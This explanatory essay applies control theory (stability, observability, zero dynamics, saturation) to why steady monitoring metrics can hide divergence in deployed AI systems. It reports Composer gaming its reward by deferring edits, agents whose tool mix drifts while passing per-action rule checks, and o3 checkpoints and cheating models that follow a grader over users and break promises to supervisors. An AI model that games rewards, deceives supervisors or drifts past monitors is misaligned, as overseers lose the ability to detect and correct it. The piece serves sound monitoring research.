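# Why steady-looking behaviour metrics can hide divergence in deployed AI systems

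## What stability means and why a steady reading does not show it

In control theory, the study of how to steer systems and keep them where they should be, stability is a property of how a system moves. A stable system that starts near a resting point stays near it, and under stronger definitions it also returns to it. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out this theory of stability in his 1892 thesis. It drew little notice until the Cold War, when engineers found that it worked for aerospace guidance systems that other methods could not handle. It is now a basic tool of control theory.

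When people who run AI systems ask whether a system is stable, they often mean whether the figures on its monitoring dashboard have stayed about the same lately. Figures that vary little over the period in which someone watches them are steady. Steadiness describes past readings, whereas stability concerns how the system would behave next, including after a disturbance it has not yet encountered. A system can have steady readings without being stable, and its behaviour can then move far from what its makers intended while the readings barely change.

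### A coding model and its dashboard

Composer is the coding model inside Cursor, a programming tool. In March 2026 (the date given by Daily Dose of Data Science), Cursor described how it retrains Composer on users' reactions. The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from live use. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it. Each round takes about five hours.

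The state of this system is everything that, together with its future inputs, determines how it will behave next. That means the weights above all, but also the rules that turn reactions into rewards and the interaction records waiting for the next round. A metric is a number computed from what Cursor can observe. In a test of retrained versions of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more, and that users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less. Two lines of algebra hold both ideas:

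x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

The state is x, and t counts rounds. The function f is the average effect of one round of retraining, and w is noise from chance differences in which users turn up and what problems they bring. The metric is y, h is the calculation that produces it, and v is sampling error. For Composer, h reduces all the model's weights to one percentage.

At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Nothing in the reward reversed that incentive, and Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates "decrease precipitously" if left alone. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

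That is a success for monitoring, but it depended on somebody watching the editing rate. Suppose the only metric had been the share of edits that persist. An edit that Composer withholds never enters that share, and the edits it still makes are the safe ones, so the figure would probably have held level or improved. (When a metric cannot see the changing part of the state at all, control theory speaks of a failure of observability.)

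### From equilibrium to input-to-state stability

The definitions are easiest with the noise switched off. An equilibrium is a state x\* that the system stays in if nothing disturbs it:

f(x\*) = x\*

For Composer, an equilibrium would be a set of weights and surrounding conditions that another round of training leaves unchanged on average. A system can have several equilibria. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give the example of a pendulum with friction in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. It can rest hanging straight down or standing straight up, but after a nudge it returns to its original position only if it was hanging down.

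An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if the state stays as close to it as anyone cares to demand, provided that it starts close enough. For every tolerance ε > 0 there must be a starting distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x\*| < δ implies |x(t) − x\*| < ε for all later t.

This promises no return. A frictionless pendulum that someone taps will swing in a small arc for ever, and it satisfies the definition. Asymptotic stability adds the return: the equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense, and from every start near enough to it,

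x(t) → x\* as t → ∞.

Asymptotic stability requires both that paths starting near a point stay near it and that they eventually converge to it. Dahleh and colleagues describe a system on the plane in which every path, except the one that starts and stays at the centre, ends at the same point on a circle. But a path that starts just past that point travels nearly the whole way round before it arrives. The point is therefore unstable, because some paths make this long trip however close to the point they start. In a deployed system, the harm may occur during that trip.

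Asymptotic stability also sets no deadline. Exponential stability does, by requiring the distance to shrink at least as fast as a fixed geometric rate:

|x(t) − x\*| ≤ C ρᵗ |x(0) − x\*|, with C a constant and 0 < ρ < 1.

The rule x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) is the simplest case. Its equilibrium is zero, ρ is 0.9, and any deviation halves in about seven steps.

Real systems never get to run undisturbed, so the noise has to come back in. Input-to-state stability is the demand that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. In the discrete-time form that *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) sets out, and with the equilibrium written in, it reads

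|x(t) − x\*| ≤ β(|x(0) − x\*|, t) + γ(largest |w(s)| before t).

The β term carries the effect of the starting point and shrinks to zero over time. The γ term is a gain, which is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of the largest one. For x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the gain multiplies the largest disturbance by ten, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Disturbances no larger than 0.01 therefore eventually keep the state within 0.1 of zero, wherever it started.

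One might expect any system that returns when left alone to cope with small disturbances too. Linear systems do. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives a one-line counterexample for the rest, in continuous time, where dx/dt is the speed of the state and u is the disturbance:

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u

With u at zero, the system reduces to dx/dt = −x, which is exponentially stable from every starting point. With u held at 1, the state grows without bound. It can also do so when the disturbance fades to zero. For example, if u = 1/√(2t+2) and the state starts at √2, the solution is x = √(2t+2). By time 49 the disturbance has fallen to 0.1 and the state has reached 10; by time 4,999 they are 0.01 and 100. The disturbance is multiplied by a factor that grows with the state, and a test on the undisturbed system cannot reveal that factor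 because setting u = 0 removes it. Sontag fixes the example by adding a linear term to the stabilising feedback. The repaired system also returns to zero when undisturbed, so an engineer who observed both systems only under those conditions could not tell which one would withstand a disturbance.

All these definitions cover more starting points and disturbances than anyone could test one by one. Lyapunov instead looked for a single quantity that behaves like the energy of a marble slowed by friction as it settles at the bottom of a bowl. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else in some region, and falls along every path in that region. If such a function exists, the state must approach the equilibrium, and nobody needs to compute the individual paths. In discrete time, Dahleh and colleagues note, the quantity to check is V(next state) − V(present state).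 For x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), V = x² works because each step multiplies V by 0.81, reducing it by 19%.

When the system is disturbed, the requirement on V is looser. V may rise by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance, but must otherwise fall. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) notes that the existence of such a function is equivalent to input-to-state stability. Finding and verifying one for a learned system is hard. A dashboard number does not qualify just because it is falling, since V must be a function of the whole state, be zero only at the equilibrium, and fall along every path the system could take, including those it has not taken.

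### Small steps and no limit

In Sontag's example the state slows down for ever and still has no limit. The same thing happens in a sum that needs no control theory at all. Let a system move by 1 in its first round, 1/2 in its second, 1/3 in its third, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., the thousandth term is 0.001 and the millionth is a millionth. Yet the total is about 7.5 after a thousand terms and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit because each doubling of the number of terms adds at least 1/2. For example, 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, and of the next eight.

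At five hours a round, a thousand rounds take about seven months. An engineer who then compared the newest version with the one before it would find a difference of 0.001 and might conclude that the system had settled. Over the next thousand rounds, the system would move a further 0.69, nearly 700 times that difference. This matters because comparing a new version with its predecessor is a natural release check. Jackson and colleagues' reason for running their test suites before deployment is that an update may be worse than the previous version. Such a check is good at catching a sudden break, but it doesn't limit the sum of many small changes that each pass.

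By contrast, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... converges to 2. The remaining distance always equals the latest step, so a tiny step means the sum is close to its limit. More generally, if every later step is at most a fraction ρ < 1 of the one before it, the remaining distance is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the latest step, or nine times for ρ = 0.9. In the first series, the harmonic series, the ratio between neighbouring steps approaches 1 (it is 0.999 at the thousandth), so no such ρ holds for all later steps and the bound doesn't apply. A small step therefore shows that a sum is near its limit only when there is a guarantee about all future steps, which a log of past steps does not provide.

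A fixed rule can produce the same slow growth without a hand-written schedule of shrinking steps. Under the rule x(t+1) = x(t) + e^(−x(t)), x grows roughly as the logarithm of time and has no equilibrium.

### Three series with the same shocks

Noise makes the problem harder because the steps do not shrink even in a stable system. For example, three series might each receive random shocks w with a standard deviation of 1 in the metric's units. The first is pulled back towards zero: x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t). The second is a random walk, which keeps every shock permanently: x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t). The third is a slow linear trend with scatter around it: x(t) = 0.01t + w(t).

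In the series with the pull, each step multiplies the variance by 0.81 and adds the variance of one shock. The variance stops changing when it equals the variance of the shock w divided by 0.19, the same 19% that V lost per step above. *AR(1) processes*, a lecture on this family of models, works through the calculation with the same coefficient of 0.9 and a small constant added at each step. The distribution settles into the same bell curve whether the series starts around −3 or around +3, although the state itself never stops moving.

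The random walk has no such balance. Its expected value stays at the starting point, but, as *Stochastic Processes* derives by adding up the shocks, its variance after t steps is t times the variance of one shock. The trend has constant variance around a centre that moves. Starting each series at zero gives these typical distances from the start:

| Steps | With pull (0.9) | Random walk | Trend: position of the centre |
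|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 100 | 100 |

Over five or ten steps, the table gives little evidence of which series are stable. The first two rules differ only by a pull of 0.1x, which is a tenth the size of an ordinary shock when x is around 1. The trend looks the calmest of the three. Unlike the others, its readings scatter independently around a line, and that line rises by only 0.2 over twenty steps, well within the scatter. Ranking the three by variance over a short window would therefore put the trend first, even though it is moving away at a constant rate.

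People can also see trends where there are none. According to Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, repeated simulations of the same random walk will often show significant-looking trends, both up and down. The models differ in their forecasts. In *Notes on the random walk model*, Nau compares the uncertainty bands around these forecasts. The bands keep their width for a constant mean, widen very slowly for a linear trend, and widen fast for a random walk.

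Economists faced this problem around 1990, when they debated whether shocks to national income fade or last. Cochrane (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, wrote that in finite samples series with lasting shocks and series with fading ones "cannot be distinguished". If a random walk's coefficient is changed from 1 to 0.999, the series returns to its mean, but no sample of ordinary length will reveal the change. Adding a random walk with tiny steps to a series that does return to its mean stops it from returning, and this is also hard to see. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, generalized the second example. Because the random-walk part can be arbitrarily small, for any test and any sample length there are series that never settle around a mean but that the test has almost no power to detect.

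In a simulation in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, Cochrane generated samples of 100 observations from a series with a coefficient of 0.95 and fitted two models to each, one that allows a return to a mean and one that uses only step-to-step changes. Their average squared errors were 1.03 and 1.04 one step ahead, but 14.5 and 31.4 fifty steps ahead. In a variant with some carry-over between neighbouring shocks, the changes-only model forecast better at one step (1.10 against 1.27) but much worse at fifty (71.5 against 47.1). Dashboards check the next reading, and accuracy there is a poor guide to where a series will be in the long run.

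Data can still help, because the impossibility applies only to tests that must separate every returning series from every wandering one. Cochrane suggests adding a restriction, such as asking only whether the random-walk part exceeds a stated size. For a monitoring team, this means deciding beforehand how much drift, over how many rounds, would matter. It also makes it less important whether a series is formally convergent. A series with a coefficient of 0.999 does return, but it takes about 690 steps to halve a deviation, or nearly five months at five hours a step. Meanwhile, shocks of size 1 push it a typical distance of 22 from its mean, so an operator has little reason to care that such a system is formally stable.

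### Level, returning and right

Asking whether a system is stable combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the metric is level, whether the system returns to a state after a disturbance, and whether that state is the intended one.

A metric's record shows whether the metric stayed level during the period it covers. That can be misleading, as when a trend is too slow to notice in that period.

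Whether the state returns depends on f, and the most direct evidence comes from a push large enough to stand out from the noise. Suppose the series with the pull and the random walk are each moved ten units from where they were. After twenty steps, the series with the pull will on average be 1.2 units away, give or take 2.3, while the random walk will on average still be ten units away, give or take 4.5. Twenty readings without a push would provide much weaker evidence. Pushing a live system has drawbacks, though, and for a language model it is not obvious what the push should be or which distance to measure.

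A system's dynamics alone cannot show whether the equilibrium it settles into is the right one. Dahleh and colleagues place the equilibrium of interest at zero before they define anything, because a change of coordinates can always put it there. The same change works for an equilibrium that nobody wanted, and a Lyapunov function could prove convergence to it just as rigorously.

*Stochastic Processes* gives a statistical counterpart, a process that draws one random number X at the start, after which each reading is X plus fresh noise. Every run is level. The readings scatter around X with constant variance, and a longer record gives a better estimate of X. But if the intended value was zero, nothing in the scatter reveals the error. To find it, someone has to compare the readings with a specification or reference measurement from outside the record.

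Composer's decline could have ended in such a state. The incentive to defer edits never reversed, so the model would likely have ended up seldom editing anything. If a batch of unusual users had disturbed that habit, retraining under the same reward would have tended to restore it. Cursor caught the problem while the editing rate was still falling. If it had looked only after the decline ended, it would have seen a low, steady rate, small differences between successive versions, and a prompt return to the same rate after a test push.

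## When the metric cannot see the part that is changing

If Cursor had watched only the share of Composer's edits that persist, the edits that the model withheld would never have entered the figure. A system with just two parts can have the same fault:

x1(t+1) = 0.9x1(t) + w(t)

x2(t+1) = 1.02x2(t)

y(t) = x1(t)

The first part, x1, is the earlier series with a pull towards zero, which shocks of size 1 keep at a typical distance of 2.3 from zero. The second part, x2, grows by 2% a step, so after 200 steps it is 52 times its starting size. The metric y contains only x1, and x1 does not depend on x2, so once x1 has settled into its usual scatter, the variance of y stays constant however large x2 becomes. With the random walk and the slow trend, the trouble was noise and a short record, but here even a million perfect readings of y would add no information about x2.

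### Observability and detectability

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea of observability around 1960. A system is observable if you can work out its state from the record of its metrics and inputs. Dahleh and colleagues call a state unobservable if, whatever the inputs, it gives the same readings as the state zero. With the noise switched off, the states x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x1 = 0, x2 = 1,000 both give an endless row of zeros.

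For linear systems a short calculation settles the matter. Write the system as x(t+1) = Ax(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), where the matrix A turns the present state into the next one and the row C holds the weight of each part of the state in the metric. The first reading is then Cx(0), the second CAx(0), the third CA²x(0). For a state with n parts, stack the first n of these rows:

C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹

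The rank of the stack is the number of independent rows in it, and the system is observable exactly when the rank is n. In the example, n is 2, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.9, 0). The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. Collecting more data does not help, because a state that stays hidden for n steps stays hidden for any number of steps. Changing the inputs does not help either, because anyone who knows the inputs can subtract their effect from the readings, which leaves the same problem.

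The timing of the readings can also matter. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a particle that swings back and forth while its position is sampled at regular intervals. If the interval is exactly half a swing period, or a multiple of that, the readings contain no information about the particle's velocity. At any other interval, two readings are enough to determine it. A team that reads a metric once a week could miss a weekly cycle for the same reason.

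Most systems have some part that no metric shows, and this is often harmless. If the second rule were x2(t+1) = 0.5x2(t), x2 would still be unobservable, but it would halve at each step and soon be negligible. Detectability is a weaker property than observability. It requires only that the metrics show every part of the state that does not die out by itself. A detectable system may still have hidden motion, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) points out that this motion is at least stable.

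Eigenvectors are the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks the state. A linear system is observable if no eigenvector v gives Cv = 0. It is detectable if this holds for every eigenvector whose stretching factor has magnitude 1 or more. The two-part system is not even detectable, because A stretches the direction (0, 1) by a factor of 1.02 and C gives that direction no weight.

Better software cannot make up for the failure. In control theory, an observer is a calculation that estimates the state from the metrics and inputs, with an error that shrinks to zero. Peet's *Observability* proves that an observer exists if and only if the system is detectable. Detectability is necessary because, if the hidden part starts away from zero while the inputs stay at zero and the observer starts at zero, the observer receives only zeros. Its estimate then stays at zero forever while the true state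 grows without limit.

Fitting a model to the logs does not help either. Gilbert (1963) showed that a linear system splits into up to four subsystems, according to whether the inputs can affect them and whether they affect the metrics. Only the subsystem that meets both conditions affects how the metrics respond to the inputs. A team could therefore fit a model that predicts its dashboard perfectly but has no term for the part that is growing.

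### A faint link to the metric

Total invisibility is a special case. More often the hidden part leaks into the metric a little, so let the metric be

y(t) = x1(t) + 0.001x2(t)

The two rows are now (1, 0.001) and (0.9, 0.00102). They are independent, the rank is 2, and the system is formally observable. Without noise, two readings give x2 exactly:

x2(0) = (y(1) − 0.9y(0)) / 0.00012

With noise, the shock w(0) enters the numerator. Dividing by 0.00012 turns a shock of size 1 into an error of about 8,300 in the estimate of x2. If x2 starts at 1, this is what it adds to a metric that ordinarily scatters by 2.3:

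| Step | x2 | Its contribution to the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 52 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 380 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 2,755 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 19,956 | 20 |

The contribution matches the ordinary scatter only at step 391, when x2 is about 2,300 times its starting size. Even an analyst who knew both rules exactly and combined all the readings in the best possible way would have an equally clear signal only 16 steps earlier. Making the link ten times stronger would bring the signal forward by 116 steps. Once the metric reacts, little time is left, because x2 doubles every 35 steps.

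So the rank test, which gives only a yes-or-no result, can pass a system that nobody could monitor in practice. For a graded result, engineers use the singular values of the stacked rows, which measure how strongly each direction of the state affects the readings. Here the larger is about 1.3 and the smaller about 0.00009.

### Motion behind a constant metric

In the examples so far, the metric gave the hidden part little or no weight. Feedback can hide a part that would otherwise show clearly. Suppose that

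y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.1z(t) + u(t)

z(t+1) = 1.02z(t)

where u is an input that an operator or an automatic rule chooses. With u at zero, the growth of z soon pulls y upwards. But if y starts at zero and the rule is u(t) = −0.1z(t), y stays at exactly zero while z goes on growing by 2% a step. Control theorists call the motion that remains when the starting state and the inputs hold the metric at zero the zero dynamics of the system. (Zero again stands for any constant level.)

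Isidori (2013), in *The zero dynamics of a nonlinear system*, gives the general form in continuous time. In the simplest case, suitable coordinates divide the state into the metric y and an internal part z:

dz/dt = f(z, y)

dy/dt = q(z, y) + b(z, y)u

Holding the metric y at zero requires the input to be u = −q(z, 0)/b(z, 0). Then z follows dz/dt = f(z, 0), and no other input is available to steer it. If z settles to an equilibrium from every starting point, the system is called minimum phase, and keeping the metric flat is safe. If z diverges, it does so while the metric stays flat. Isidori describes the feedback that holds y at zero as one that "induces loss of observability".

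A real metric fluctuates slightly even when it looks steady, and an internal part that behaves well when the metric is perfectly constant may not behave well under these fluctuations. In a linear system, asymptotically stable zero dynamics also tolerate small movements of y, but Isidori notes that this does not follow in nonlinear systems. The same problem appeared in Sontag's counterexample, where a system that returned to rest when undisturbed could diverge under a fading disturbance.

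A change that the metric misses can still show up in the log of inputs. In the example above, u grows by 2% a step along with z, so anyone who reads u as well as y can track the change.

### A backlog and an average

Suppose a server can answer one request a second but receives 1.05 a second. Its throughput stays at one request a second while the backlog grows by 0.05 a second, or 180 an hour. After eight hours, 1,440 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 24 minutes, but the server still spends the same time on each request and the quality of its answers hasn't changed. Throughput would also be one request a second if demand had fallen to 0.95 and the backlog were shrinking.

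The lecture notes *Controllable and Observable Subspaces* contain a similar linear system, in which x1(t+1) = x1(t) + u(t), x2(t+1) = x1(t) + x2(t), and the metric is x1. If x1 is the surplus of arrivals over capacity, x2 is the running total of that surplus. When x1 stays at 0.05, the metric is flat while x2 grows without limit. Someone who knows these equations can calculate from x1 how much x2 has grown, but not its starting value. In this case the problem is easy to fix, because counting waiting requests is no harder than counting finished ones.

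An average can miss change in a different way, because opposite changes in its parts cancel out. Suppose a model serves two equally large groups of users and makes errors on 10% of requests from each. Every month its error rate rises by one percentage point in the first group and falls by one point in the second. After ten months the rates are 20% and 0%, but the average has been 10% at every reading. In the terms of the rank test, C is (½, ½) and the state is moving in the direction (1, −1), so their product is zero.

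The average even becomes slightly steadier. If the monitoring team samples the same fixed number of requests from each group, the sampling variance of the average is proportional to the sum of p(1 − p) over the two groups, where p is each group's error rate. That sum falls by 11%, from 0.18 at the start to 0.16 after ten months, so an operator who took low variance as a good sign would be slightly more reassured by the end.

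Reporting each group separately works for two groups that someone has already identified. But twenty yes-or-no attributes of users and requests define more than a million groups, most of them too small to give a usable error rate. A monitoring team only needs its metrics to determine the particular quantities it cares about, not the whole state. This property is called functional observability, and to achieve it the team must first name those quantities.

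### Permitted actions in a changing mix

An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task by taking actions, typically calls to software tools. Operators often control agents with rules that check each action separately. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) treats such a check as a metric that is 1 if the agent has broken a rule and 0 if it has not. But when operators admitted the agent, they may have approved a property of its whole sequence of actions, such as mostly reading data and only occasionally changing it. Two sequences can both score 0 when only one of them has the approved mix, and the paper's impossibility theorem is essentially that no calculation from the score can then tell them apart.

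Fernandez simulated an agent with six tools in three scenarios. For the first 50 steps, the agent chose safe tools 75% of the time, borderline ones 20% and risky ones 5%. In one scenario, these probabilities then shifted linearly to 15%, 75% and 10%. In another, they stayed near their starting values while the agent's delegation chains grew from one level to five. In the third, which was meant to imitate a change in the agent's instructions, they ended at 20%, 60% and 20%. The rules banned two tools and any delegation chain longer than ten levels.

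The agent broke no rules in three runs of 300 steps and three of 1,000. The setup guaranteed this, because neither of the two banned tools was among the six the agent could call, and its chains never came near ten levels. The runs illustrate the theorem, but they don't show how often rules in real use would miss such a shift.

The more informative part is the alternative metric. Fernandez stored a summary of the first 50 steps and never updated it. A deviation score then combined three things: the distance between the current and stored tool mix, the average risk rating of the agent's actions, and the change in the length of its delegation chains. These are the delays between the start of the drift and the moment when the score reached 0.20:

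| Scenario | Delay in 300-step run | Delay in 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mix | 206 | 744 |
| Delegation | 80 | 286 |
| Context | 208 | 752 |

Fernandez reports delays of 9 to 258 steps from the onset of drift, but the upper figure should be 208, because 258 is counted from the start of the run and the drift began at step 50. Delays in the longer runs fall far outside the reported range. The 9-step delay comes from a separate test on the workflow automation tool n8n, with a different alarm threshold of 0.30.

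The alarm came at similar points in the drift period in the short and long runs, although the raw delays differed. In the tool-mix scenario, it came after 82% of the drift period in the short run and 78% in the long one. For delegation, the figures were 32% and 30%. The score evidently depends on how far behaviour has moved, so a drift four times slower takes about four times as long to detect. With the threshold at 0.20, most of the change in tool mix had already happened before the alarm. The final score in the short tool-mix run was only 0.217, compared with 0.15 for the approved opening period.

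Most of the evidence comes from simulations. The n8n test used a live workflow. Another test ran in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, but a program stood in for the language model and picked the tools. Fernandez leaves testing agents with a real language model to future work.

Fernandez's theoretical claim that hidden drift can be "arbitrarily large" is also too strong. The proof picks one sequence that passes the rules and deviates by some amount Δ, then blends the approved behaviour towards it step by step. This only shows that deviation can grow up to Δ without an alarm. The deviation score cannot grow without limit, because it is a weighted average of three quantities that each lie between 0 and 1. Bounded drift is still a problem for an operator, since what the agent does may change completely within the bound.

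### Two tendencies behind the same behaviour

Fernandez's agent changed what it did, so a better metric could detect the change. A change is harder to detect when it affects only the reason for a behaviour. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, both tendencies lead to the same answers, and any metric computed from those answers has the same value for both.

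Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the longer *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they describe a way to measure it. They have the grader reward something other than what users want, and check which the model follows.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. They did this instead of stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test and act accordingly. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then measured how much the copies differed in how often they wrote in a given style. An earlier version, with documents about only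 one party, failed because models inferred that the other parties had the same preference.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upwards during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

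The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty while leadership wants finished tasks. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

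The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents. Ordinary monitoring would thus have found the broken promises. It would not have found that they depended on what the model believed about its grader, and this is what someone would need to know to predict its behaviour under a different grader or none. (Control engineers have a related requirement called persistent excitation, which is that inputs must vary enough to reveal every quantity a system is estimating.)

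Results from two cheating models give the measure some independent support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. On one style feature, the cheating version's mean gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model's tendency to cheat was weaker.

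The trend over training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method assumes that the invented documents change only the beliefs they are meant to change. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not change its beliefs.

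### Training a policy to reveal its state

Developers can also try to build a system whose actions reveal its state. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) tried this in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, using a simulated aircraft that has to stay near a target. An estimator has to work out the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target using only the aircraft's steering commands.

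A good way to do the flying task is to circle tightly around the target. The bank angle is then the same at every point of the circle, so the commands are constant apart from noise, and the estimator cannot use them to work out where on the circle the aircraft is. Flying the task well therefore produces a level metric that carries almost no information.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird trained one control policy (the rule that turns the aircraft's state into a steering command) with a reward for staying near the target. They trained a second with an additional reward whenever the estimator's guess was close to the truth. They then simulated 14,500 flights and compared the estimator's errors after 200 seconds:

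| Error in estimated position | Task reward only | With reward for being observable |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all flights | 274.3 m | 12.15 m |
| Mean, without diverged task-only flights | 21.77 m | 12.15 m |
| Median, without diverged task-only flights | 3.85 m | 1.29 m |

The contrast in the first row is so large because the estimate left the area altogether in 32% of task-only flights. The other two rows exclude those flights, which favours the task-only policy, but the observable policy's error is still much smaller. The observable policy also flew almost as well, with a task reward about 1% lower at the 80th percentile, though it needed more than twice as many training episodes.

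The observable policy flew almost the same circle, with its centre slightly to one side. Its commands at any single moment did not reveal the full state. In the flight that Enriquez Fernandez and Bird analysed in detail, every direction of the state showed clearly in the record only after about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits.

The estimator used the aircraft's equations of motion and the policy itself, and it had to estimate a state of only four numbers. Nobody monitoring a language model would have these advantages. A developer who wanted to reward a language model for being observable would first have to decide which few quantities an observer should be able to infer from its behaviour. Composer's edit rate would have been a good candidate.

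## When correction keeps the metric level

A metric can measure exactly the right thing and still stay level while conditions get worse, because something keeps correcting it. Suppose y is the amount by which a service misses its target, d is an outside disturbance that pushes y up, and u is a correction that an automatic rule adjusts once a day:

y(t) = d(t) + u(t)

u(t+1) = u(t) − 0.5y(t)

Everything starts at zero, and d rises by 0.01 a day. Each day the rule removes half of the current miss and the rise in d adds 0.01, so y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.01. Within about a week, y settles at 0.02, where the two effects balance. After that, u falls by 0.01 a day, which cancels the rise in d.

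Now suppose that u cannot go below −1:

| Day | Disturbance d | Correction u | Metric y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| 102 | 1.02 | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| 110 | 1.10 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The correction reaches its limit on day 102, a condition control engineers call saturation, and y then climbs by 0.01 a day. The disturbance follows the same pattern as before, so that week's events will not explain the climb.

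The level reading equals the daily rise in d divided by 0.5, so it shows how fast the disturbance is growing. It doesn't show how much correction is left, because it is the same on day 10 as on day 100. It is also hard to detect in noise. If the rule works from readings with a random error of 0.1, y and u both scatter by about 0.06 around their paths. The offset in y is only a third of that scatter, whereas by day 30 u has moved by 0.28, or about five times the scatter. On day 60 the correction is −0.58 and falling by 0.01 a day, so at that rate it will run out in 42 days.

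### Where the information goes

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, argued in 1956 that an uninformative record is the mark of a good regulator. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *cybernetics regulation in biological systems selection 7* (2019) reproduces his example of a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 8* (2019) reproduces a further extract, in which a skilled provider gets through hard times without the family noticing anything unusual.

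When correction hides disturbances from the metric, a log of the corrections can still reveal them. *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains Ashby's best-known result, that a regulator can block disturbances completely only if it has at least as many counteractions as there are disturbances. If it used the same counteraction for two different disturbances, they would lead to two different outcomes. So when each disturbance needs its own counteraction, a log of the counteractions identifies the disturbances. In the example, subtracting u from y gives the disturbance d exactly.

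*When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) makes a similar point about simple control loops. When the controller is strong, the remaining error may be too small to distinguish from zero, even though the controller's output is easy to see. The paper also describes a test for unknown controllers, in which an investigator pushes on a quantity that ought to move. If it hardly moves, the investigator looks for something else that moved against the push. The test works only if the push is small and slow enough for the controller to counteract.

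### Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, the autopilot was flying a China Airlines Boeing 747 towards Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when the outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle and then lost all power. The thrust of the other engines tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, the proper remedy for uneven thrust, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9°.

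The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), from the US agency that investigates air accidents, gives these readings from the flight recorder:

| Time | Roll angle | Control wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 2° left | 7° left |
| 10:13:10 | 3° left | about 20° left |
| 10:13:43 | about 3° left | 22.9° left (limit) |
| 10:13:58 | level | about 22.9° left |
| 10:14:33 | 23° right | about 22° left |
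| 10:14:50 | 64° right | 20° left |

In the first 73 seconds of the table, the roll angle changed by about one degree while the wheel deflection more than tripled. Roll was the regulated metric, and the wheel deflection was correcting it. Once the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll the other way, slowly at first. It then fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

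The correction also made the underlying problem worse. Holding the wings up with the wheel alone made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it down. As the speed fell, the autopilot had to turn the wheel even further.

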